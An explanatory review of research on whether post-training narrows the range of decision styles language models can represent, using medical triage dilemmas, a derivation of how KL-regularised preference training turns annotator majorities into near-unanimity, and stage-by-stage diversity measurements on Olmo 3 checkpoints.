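# Does post-training narrow the range of decision styles a language model can represent?

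## Decision styles, training stages and what counts as faithful

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Post-trained models are more dependable than base models, and their answers tend to vary less, so researchers have asked whether post-training also narrows the range of *decision styles* a model can reproduce. A decision style is a stable tendency in choosing between defensible options, such as preferring caution to boldness or following rules rather than judging by outcomes.

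Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave a medical triage scenario to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. A car hits a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief, and a medic must decide whom to treat first. The thief has the more serious injuries. With a plain triage prompt, the model chose the thief, citing the severity of the injuries. When the prompt put high weight on moral deservingness, it chose the other patient, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

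Neither choice is a medical error. They differ on moral desert, a *decision-maker attribute*, which is a measurable dimension of a decision style with a high and a low end. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 62 triage scenarios built around moral desert and five other attributes.

| Attribute | A decision-maker at the high end | Scenarios |
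|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | keeps to the rule even where the context suggests an exception | 3 |
| Fairness | gives no one priority for identity, group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | accepts a somewhat worse expected outcome for a narrower spread of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | stays with the current patient and does not switch to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | favours patients with more moral merit | 12 |
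| Utilitarianism | seeks the greatest net benefit for the group | 21 |

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each option as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The work is part of In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme aims to develop algorithmic decision-makers for battlefield triage that share the key attributes of trusted humans (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Trusted humans differ, so such a system needs to represent a range of decision styles.

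### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a post-trained model answers "Paris". *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect variety from base models. If many people on the internet have answered the same question in different ways, the training objective rewards the model for giving each answer in proportion to its frequency. The paper adds that post-training objectives lack this property.

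*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually comes first. Developers still train the model to predict the next piece of text, but now on prompts paired with answers they have chosen, which it learns to imitate. If the data contain a single target answer for each question, the model best meets this objective by giving that answer with probability one.

*Preference training* uses comparisons between answers, which show a model what to avoid as well as what to imitate, whereas SFT shows it only what to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, with weight β, limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and a larger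 β keeps it closer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model, by training the language model directly on the pairs.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human judgment with a test. The model gets a reward when its answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code runs as required. No such test exists for the thief scenario, so this training can affect decision styles only indirectly.

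The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish the model from each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that goes from base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning, with every checkpoint and dataset public. It also describes a variant trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which lets researchers see what that method does alone. Leading models no longer follow such a simple sequence. Lambert reports that by 2026 many went through repeated rounds of training, and some developers trained specialist models and then distilled them into one, as Kimi K3's developer did with nine specialists.

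At every stage, the model's output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Sampling* means drawing from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Ravichandran and colleagues used greedy decoding to make their results repeatable, so their baseline run does not show how often sampled answers would have favoured the thief.

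### Four meanings of range

A claim that post-training narrows a model's range can refer to four separate things, and the evidence for them differs.

The *default distribution* is how often a model gives each answer when the prompt names no perspective. A developer may want a narrow default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a default does little harm if the user can override it.

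*Instructed steerability* is how faithfully a model takes a perspective that the prompt describes in words, as the moral desert prompt did.

*Few-shot steerability* is how well a model infers a person's or group's tendencies from examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from the more familiar use of examples to show a model what task it faces. Examples of translation bring out a skill the model already has, whereas ten past decisions by a particular medic carry new information, and the model has to keep several hypotheses about that medic open and revise them as the examples come in. Confusingly, Dierking's group uses "in-context steerability" for steering with instructions, while Sorensen's uses it mainly for steering with examples.

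*Population match* is how closely the frequencies of a model's answers follow those of a group of people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) measured it on 1,618 real moral dilemmas, each with a distribution of human judgments. The models matched the human distribution only on dilemmas where people largely agreed.

A model can have a very narrow default distribution and still have excellent instructed steerability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is given the thief scenario 100 times under each of three prompts. It treats the thief first 97 times when the prompt names no perspective and 98 times when the prompt asks for low moral desert. When the prompt asks for high moral desert, it treats the other patient first 95 times. Anyone who looked only at the default results would wrongly conclude that the model could not stand in for a medic who weighs conduct.

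Now suppose the prompt contains five past decisions by such a medic, without describing the pattern, and the model still treats the thief first 90 times. Its few-shot steerability is poor. If 60 of 100 real medics would start with the thief, its population match is also poor, off by 37 percentage points. In contrast, a model that splits evenly whatever the prompt asks has a wide default but no steerability. More generally, Dierking and colleagues point out that neither a narrow default nor a loss of steerability implies the other.

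These distinctions overlap with three earlier definitions of a pluralistic model, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Its name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects a given attribute when it answers a question. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen reference population does.

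Steerable pluralism covers both instructed and few-shot steerability, and distributional pluralism is population match. Overton pluralism has no counterpart among the four, because it concerns what a response contains, not how responses vary. A model that always set out the case for each patient would be Overton-pluralistic even though its default distribution would be extremely narrow. It would also fail to simulate a population in which most people pick a side, which is one reason to doubt that a single model can satisfy all three definitions.

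The same paper contains an early test of population match. On an opinion survey, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and those of US respondents was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the post-trained version, where zero means identical distributions. The distance also increased after post-training in nearly all the other pairs. The models are old, and the test did not measure steerability.

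### What a faithful answer requires

Sorensen and colleagues call a response faithful to an attribute when it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Consistency alone is a weak requirement. Treating the thief first is consistent with low moral desert, but also with fairness, with a protocol that ranks patients by severity, and with ignoring the prompt. A stricter standard requires the model to make the right choice for reasons that fit the style, to do so in new cases, and to avoid caricature.

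The choice is the easiest part to score. Hu and colleagues use *alignment accuracy*, the share of answers whose label matches the *target*, which is the attribute value requested. If a model picks the same one of two options whether the target is high or low, it matches one of the two targets and averages 50%. When Ravichandran and colleagues ran four post-trained models without a target, three averaged 50.0% and the fourth 48.6%. Adding the target to the prompt raised the averages to between 65.7% and 75.3%, so the instructions changed many decisions, but the models still missed the target in about a quarter to a third of the tests.

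A choice can be right for the wrong reason. In another scenario from Hu's dataset, six casualties arrive and the medic has one inexperienced assistant. The medic can work with the assistant on everyone, giving all six a moderate chance of survival, or treat three alone, giving them a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, giving them a low chance. The dataset labels the split as the risk-averse option. That label is correct, though not obviously so, if moderate, high and low mean 50%, 90% and 10% and the patients' fates are independent. Both plans then save three people on average, but the variance in the number saved is 1.5 under the shared plan and 0.54 under the split.

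When prompted to be highly risk-averse, Llama 2 13B chose the split. Its main stated reason was that treating everyone together would probably lower the overall survival rate. That reason concerns the average outcome, so a medic with no aversion to risk could accept it too. The answer scores full marks for alignment accuracy but shows little sign of risk aversion. Written reasons are imperfect evidence because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. They are still worth comparing with human reasons, and Russo and colleagues collected written rationales alongside judgments for that purpose.

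A style should also carry over to cases that neither the prompt nor the training has settled in advance. The thief scenario is a poor test of this because the high moral desert prompt nearly determines the answer. It tells the model to favour patients hurt while helping others and to withhold resources from people hurt while doing wrong. The dataset is also small, with only three scenarios for protocol focus, so one changed answer moves that score by a third. Dierking and colleagues set a harder test. They trained models towards one side of a cultural value and reserved all questions about work and family for evaluation. Models can fail when the topic changes. *MillStone* (2025) cites a 2025 finding that agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others, and that small changes in question format shifted the answers considerably.

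Caricature is the opposite failure, where the model adopts the style but exaggerates it. A medic who values moral desert might treat the defender first when the two patients' injuries are close. A caricature of that medic would let the thief bleed to death while bandaging the defender's hand. Both medics choose the defender in the original scenario, so labels of high and low cannot separate them. Telling them apart would require varying the gap in severity to see where the choice flips. Cheng and colleagues' CoMPosT framework (2023) measures caricature in simulated opinions. As *Shachi* (2025) summarises it, one score tests whether an observer can tell the simulated persona from the model's default persona, and another measures how far the simulation exaggerates the persona's typical features. A good simulation should be distinguishable without being exaggerated. The wording of the target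 also matters. In the simulated social networks of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), the instructions inside the personas, and not only their demographic labels, were the main cause of polarised outcomes.

Finally, answers can differ in wording and still make the same decision, as when ten answers explain in ten different ways why the thief should go first. Counting the options chosen is the reliable way to measure variety of decision, but much of the research on post-training measures the diversity of text instead. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models at temperature 0.6 and applied several such text measures. On story writing, the post-trained Think version's answers were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. Lexical diversity, which counts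 distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the texts' meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Semantic measures can also mislead in the other direction, by making opposite decisions look similar. "Treat the thief first" and "treat the defender first" are opposite decisions, but they share a subject and most of their words. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think model's semantic diversity fell by 78%, yet a classifier trained to detect logical contradiction rated its answers as contradicting one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the model was expressing different stances or was just incoherent.

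## Why preference training turns a majority into near-unanimity

When people disagree, the usual method of preference training makes a model give the more popular answer much more often than people do. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators think a medic should treat a thief first, and the other 40 think the medic should start with the person who tried to stop the thief. A model that fully optimised the standard objective at a common setting would choose the thief about 98% of the time.

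### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y. The reference is the model at the start of preference training, usually the SFT model. Let π(y) be the same probability in the model under training, and r(y) the reward for the answer. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/q(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of π from q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β determines how strongly the objective penalizes moving π away from q.

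The optimum takes a few lines to derive. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define a new distribution g(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, g)

Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to shrink the divergence between π and g. The best possible model is g itself: the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels, which leaves

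g(a)/g(b) = [q(a)/q(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for this interpretation. Under it, setting β to 0.1 amounts to counting the annotators' evidence ten times, because exp(r/0.1) is exp(r) to the tenth power.

### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

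The rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice. It assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

so the odds of choosing a are exp(r(a) − r(b)). Say that a share p of annotators prefers a. The reward model fits the data best when its predicted probability equals p, and at that point exp(r(a) − r(b)) = p/(1 − p). Substituting this into the ratio above gives

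g(a)/g(b) = [q(a)/q(b)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent result. It covers DPO as well as RLHF.

If the reference model is evenly split, the first factor is 1. A 60/40 split among annotators means odds of 1.5. At β = 1, the model reproduces that split. At β = 0.1, its odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. A 51/49 split has odds of 1.04, which become 1.49 at β = 0.1, or about 60/40. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer when the reference model is evenly split.

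| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives each option equal probability, preference training has the same effect as sampling from the annotators' split at a temperature of β.

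The penalty has little effect here because even a large change in a two-way decision produces little KL divergence. In the 60/40 case, the two rewards differ by log 1.5, or 0.41, so moving from an even split to 98/2 adds about 0.20 to the average reward. The same move produces a KL divergence of 0.61, which at β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.06. Even complete unanimity has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69, from an even split. A penalty loose enough to let a model change how it writes whole paragraphs will barely restrain a choice between two patients.

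The result extends to longer lists of options if a single set of rewards can describe the population's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four equal probability and β = 0.1, their formula puts the leading policy above 99.99%.

They attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. One part of the penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers (entropy), and the other rewards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety, so they propose separate weights for the two parts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the maximisation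 of expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. This second account fits the sharpening better, since removing the penalty makes the sharpening worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without a penalty, a 51/49 split is enough for the optimal model to give the majority's answer every time.

The penalty does prevent strict unanimity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model gave some probability keeps some at the optimum. It presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers. The guarantee is weak, because in the 80/20 case at β = 0.1, the minority's answer would appear about once in a million samples.

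The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a developer who rescales them before training will get different splits at the same β.

Sharpening can also be useful when some annotators misread the answers, because favouring the majority filters out their errors, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. They report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. On a factual question, turning an 80/20 split into near-certainty probably improves the model. But this benefit doesn't apply to the 40 annotators who would start with the defender, because they haven't misread anything.

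### What pooled judgments leave out

The reward model is trained only on the annotators' pooled choices, which don't distinguish errors from principled disagreement. A 60/40 split might mean that 60 annotators always go by severity and 40 always consider moral desert, or that all 100 are torn and each would choose the thief six times in ten. Both populations produce the same comparisons and hence the same rewards.

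*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the judgment, why they made it and how strongly they felt.

Knowing which annotator made each choice is particularly important for decision styles, because a style only shows up as a pattern across several questions. In an invented example, three equal groups of annotators judge three scenarios, one each about risk, moral desert and rule-following. Each group picks the high option in two scenarios and the low option in the third, and the exception is different for each group. Two-thirds of annotators therefore favour the high option in every scenario. If the reference model picks both options equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal model picks the high option 99.9% of the time in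 each scenario, even though no annotator picks it in all three.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of losing the reason behind each preference. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, depending on their instructions, but a reward model trained on all the data isn't told which instruction applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. Dropping the helpfulness data would not have solved the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

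In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot has users who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it benefits the average user by 1.2 units. Yet it loses the comparison 80 to 20, because the comparison doesn't measure how strongly each user feels. Preference training would then remove mentions of the grant almost completely.

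The underlying theorem is that, when annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned rewards rank the answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule that works the same way, is the average probability that it beats another answer. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when disagreement amounts to the same kind of random noise around every answer. But no algorithm can always recover the average-benefit ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has. It also isn't obvious that a developer should always want that ranking, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

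### When the reference model is lopsided

The figures in the table assume an even reference. Xiao and colleagues studied uneven references and found a bias that remains even with a perfect reward model and β = 1. At that setting, the optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. If the reference model treats the thief first 99% of the time and annotators split 60/40 in the same direction, the trained model chooses the thief 99.3% of the time, so the choice preferred by 40% of annotators appears less than 1% of the time. They call the extreme form of this bias *preference collapse*, where the model practically disregards minority preferences.

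A lopsided reference model can also override a majority. If 60% of annotators would choose the thief but the reference does so only 1% of the time, the trained model at β = 1 chooses the thief 1.5% of the time. A smaller β lets the majority's answer prevail, but it also brings the sharpening described above. If the reference already favours the majority's answer more than the annotators do, no β can make the model match them, because training on their preferences can only raise the odds of that answer. Early stopping reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the optimum that training approaches is itself biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family does not help.

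Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by having versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B produce two responses to each prompt and comparing the responses' probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of the combined probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about decisions than it appears, because two responses can both recommend treating the thief first and still differ enormously in probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is almost always far less probable than a short one, and the researchers suspect that length explains much of the result. The reference odds for a decision depend on the total probability of all the responses that recommend it, which this test did not measure.

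### One-peaked targets and real training runs

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a target with a single peak. They argue that the size of β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction in which RLHF measures the KL divergence. Many researchers had blamed the direction because "reverse" KL, the usual choice, has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, and "forward" KL for covering them all.

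A small β can turn a slight difference in reward into a single peak. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. A single peak can also occur when rewards are equal. Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a style that was rare at the start stays rare. This often happens in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer gets the same reward.

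Between these cases, β determines which answer dominates. In one of their simulations, the reference model gave an answer with a reward of 0.75 a higher probability than one with a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the dominant answer would change at a β of about 0.13, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A small change in β can therefore replace one dominant answer with another, with a mixture appearing only over a narrow range of β.

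The results so far, like those of Slocum's and Xiao's groups, assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier and works from samples. Many preference datasets also have only one judgment for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to use similar pairs to infer how people would split.

Real training runs can end up narrower than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio, but all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. A likely reason is that the simplest form of this training reinforces a correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The more common of two equally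 good answers therefore becomes even more common, and a weak penalty corrects this only slowly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses training under idealised conditions and also concludes that maximising expected reward itself leads to collapse, so poor exploration is not the only cause.

Trained models can also stay more varied than the formula predicts. In another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a reward model on real chat prompts. The average number of functionally distinct answers to a creative prompt was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell by roughly an eighth. This is far less narrowing than the formula's 98/2 split. The optimum shows the direction in which preference training pushes a model,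 but how far the model moves has to be measured.

### Annotators who prefer familiar text

In the equal-reward case, the optimum preserves the reference model's ratio, but equally good answers get equal reward only if annotators are indifferent between them. Drawing on cognitive psychology, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which the paper calls *typicality bias*. They report this bias in preference datasets and consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse, whereas earlier work blamed the algorithms.

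The two explanations work together. The preference data contain a slight bias toward answers that are likely under the reference model, and a small β magnifies it. In a simple model of this bias, the reward for an answer is its true quality plus a small bonus, α log q(y), where q(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. In the optimum, q(y) then has an exponent of 1 + α/β instead of 1. If α is 0.1 and one of two equally good answers is ten times as likely as the other under the reference model, annotators pick the likelier one 56% of the time. But at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so an 80/20 split between equally good answers in the reference model becomes 94/6.

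Developers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, which could create a feedback loop in which narrowed models reward narrow writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Post-training made the models' stories more predictable, but it hardly increased their preference for the more predictable story when they judged pairs. For the pairs that differed most in predictability, the study put an upper limit of about 5 percentage points on the increase. This counts against a strong feedback loop in small models, but it doesn't show whether human annotators prefer predictable writing to begin with.

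It is also unclear how much typicality bias affects decisions. Annotators may like familiar phrasing, but any choice of patient can be expressed that way. The bias would narrow decision styles only if unusual decisions also tended to be worded unusually.

### Serving the average user and representing minorities

Preference training might still serve its users well overall, even if it sharpens majorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well. In its model, each user has a *utility* between 0 and 1 for each answer, which is how much they value it. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 5 means the average could be as low as a fifth of the best possible.

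The results depend on sharpness, s, which measures how reliably users pick the answer they value more. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. At s = 10, a user who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, because comparisons contain too little information about how strongly people feel. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat head to head, achieves this bound. RLHF does worse: its distortion is at least about s even when the model can move any distance from the reference, and it can grow exponentially in s when that distance is limited.

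The exponential result rests on an example with three answers. Nearly all users value answer c highly, assign a small utility of 1/s to answer a, and get nothing from answer b. A tiny minority values only b. Almost every comparison includes c, which nearly always wins, but b beats it slightly more often than a does because of the minority's votes. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model hardly ever produces c and splits evenly between a and b, the KL limit prevents training from making c common, so training moves nearly all the probability to b. With s = 10 and a minority of 3 users in 10,000, average utility is then about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 if the model had answered a.

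The example depends on annotators comparing answers that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied that case for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They showed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers being compared and those the reference model gives, not from RLHF itself. In a representative setting, distortion grows in proportion to s times a measure of this mismatch. With no mismatch, it is proportional to s, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor.

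How reassuring this is depends on where the comparisons come from. In the textbook version of RLHF, the SFT model writes the answers that annotators compare, so those answers closely match what the model produces. Developers who reuse a public dataset can be less sure of a match. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, trained a Mistral model on HH-RLHF, whose answers came from Anthropic's models. According to the summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

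Maximizing average utility can still conflict with representing minorities, as the thief scenario shows. Suppose each user gets a utility of 1 when the model makes the choice they favour and 0 otherwise. A model that always treats the thief first gives the 60/40 population an average of 0.6, the highest possible for a model that does not know whom it is serving. A model that matches the population, choosing the thief 60% of the time, averages only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so unanimity is better by this standard. In the Pell Grant case, the minority has much more at stake, so siding with it gives the highest average. Average utility therefore reflects how much people care, but maximizing it does not guarantee any group a share of the answers.

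If the model learns which view to take, it can give every user their preferred choice, for an average of 1, and the conflict disappears. The formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately. When a prompt specifies high moral desert, annotators judging how well the model follows the request may favour the defender by 95 to 5. The same small β that makes the model choose the thief almost every time by default would then make it choose the defender almost every time. In principle, preference training can therefore narrow the default distribution and improve instructed steerability at the same time, provided that the training data include such requests and annotators reward answers that follow them.

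## Which stage of training removes the variety

The sharpening described above comes from preference training. But in models whose developers publish every checkpoint, researchers usually find the largest loss of variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the default distribution of responses, because the test prompts don't specify a perspective.

### Early reports of mode collapse

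*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus compared davinci, an early GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?", which was that the question has no one answer. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97.

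Janus argued that a lower temperature could not fully explain the loss of variety. Lowering the temperature keeps the options in the same order of probability, but the two models' rankings of the numbers appeared unrelated. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the reply about bugs, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it moved far from the standard answer. When Janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the model often returned to nearly the same ending.

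Janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had said only that its method was similar and used the same human feedback data. The best-known early example of collapse "due to RLHF" therefore showed that another kind of post-training could cause it. The post also describes a case that did involve a reward model. OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and all its stories ended up at a wedding party.

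In a 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues studied how RLHF affects generalisation and diversity. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks and SFT for reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues argued that this work had not separated the effects of the training method from those of the data.

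### How the Olmo 3 study measured variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of one Olmo 3 base model and 12 models descended from it. The Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line, which answers directly, each have three checkpoints, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The remaining six checkpoints are RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base.

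The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested values. Most had 500 prompts, and every model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored the answers on four main measures. They first removed the Think models' written reasoning, so the results describe final answers.

| Measure | What it captures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | Distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for the amount of text | Higher means more varied wording |
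| Semantic diversity (SBERT) | Average distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning | 0 means the same meaning, and values near 1 mean very different meanings |
| Logical diversity (NLI) | Whether a classifier thinks the answers imply or contradict one another | 0 means they imply one another, 1 is neutral, and above 1 means they contradict on balance |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different answers, calculated from the same embeddings | 1 means all identical, and 16 means all unrelated |

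On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. The Vendi score and semantic diversity use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Lexical diversity mostly held steady or rose, as in the story-writing results described earlier.

None of the four measures counts decisions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a model could lose whole viewpoints while its text stays varied, or keep the stances that matter while its text looks uniform.

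### What each stage removed

The next table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, where semantic diversity was already down to 38% of the base's. Instruct's own SFT raised it to 62%, which can look like a smaller loss if compared only with the base, and DPO then cut it to 39%. SFT can therefore add variety to a model that has already lost it.

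The averages also hide large differences between tasks. DPO took 53 points from Instruct on one set of news summaries and 63 on predicting code output. On PRISM, the set of conversations about contested values, Instruct had lost 65 points by the end of SFT, and DPO removed only 11 more. On story writing, it had lost 49 by the end of SFT, and DPO removed another 9. So on the tasks closest to decision styles, most of the loss in both lines came before preference training.

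The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base's diversity, even though they were trained to maximise reward without a KL penalty, which the previous section showed should narrow a model. One likely reason is that they did not change much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base and 93% for the final Think model. Most of their rewards also concerned mathematics, code or checkable instructions, which have little bearing on contested questions. The loss of diversity could be large when reinforcement learning was applied directly to a model that had already been through SFT and DPO, as with Instruct, which lost 37 points on GSM8K.

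### Training data or training method

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost their variety at different stages, so Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training data caused the difference. Think's SFT data had about 2.3 million worked solutions from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data had about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several generations of GPT models. A model trained only on examples from two similar models learns a narrow range of answers. Instruct's recovery from 38% to 62% fits this explanation.

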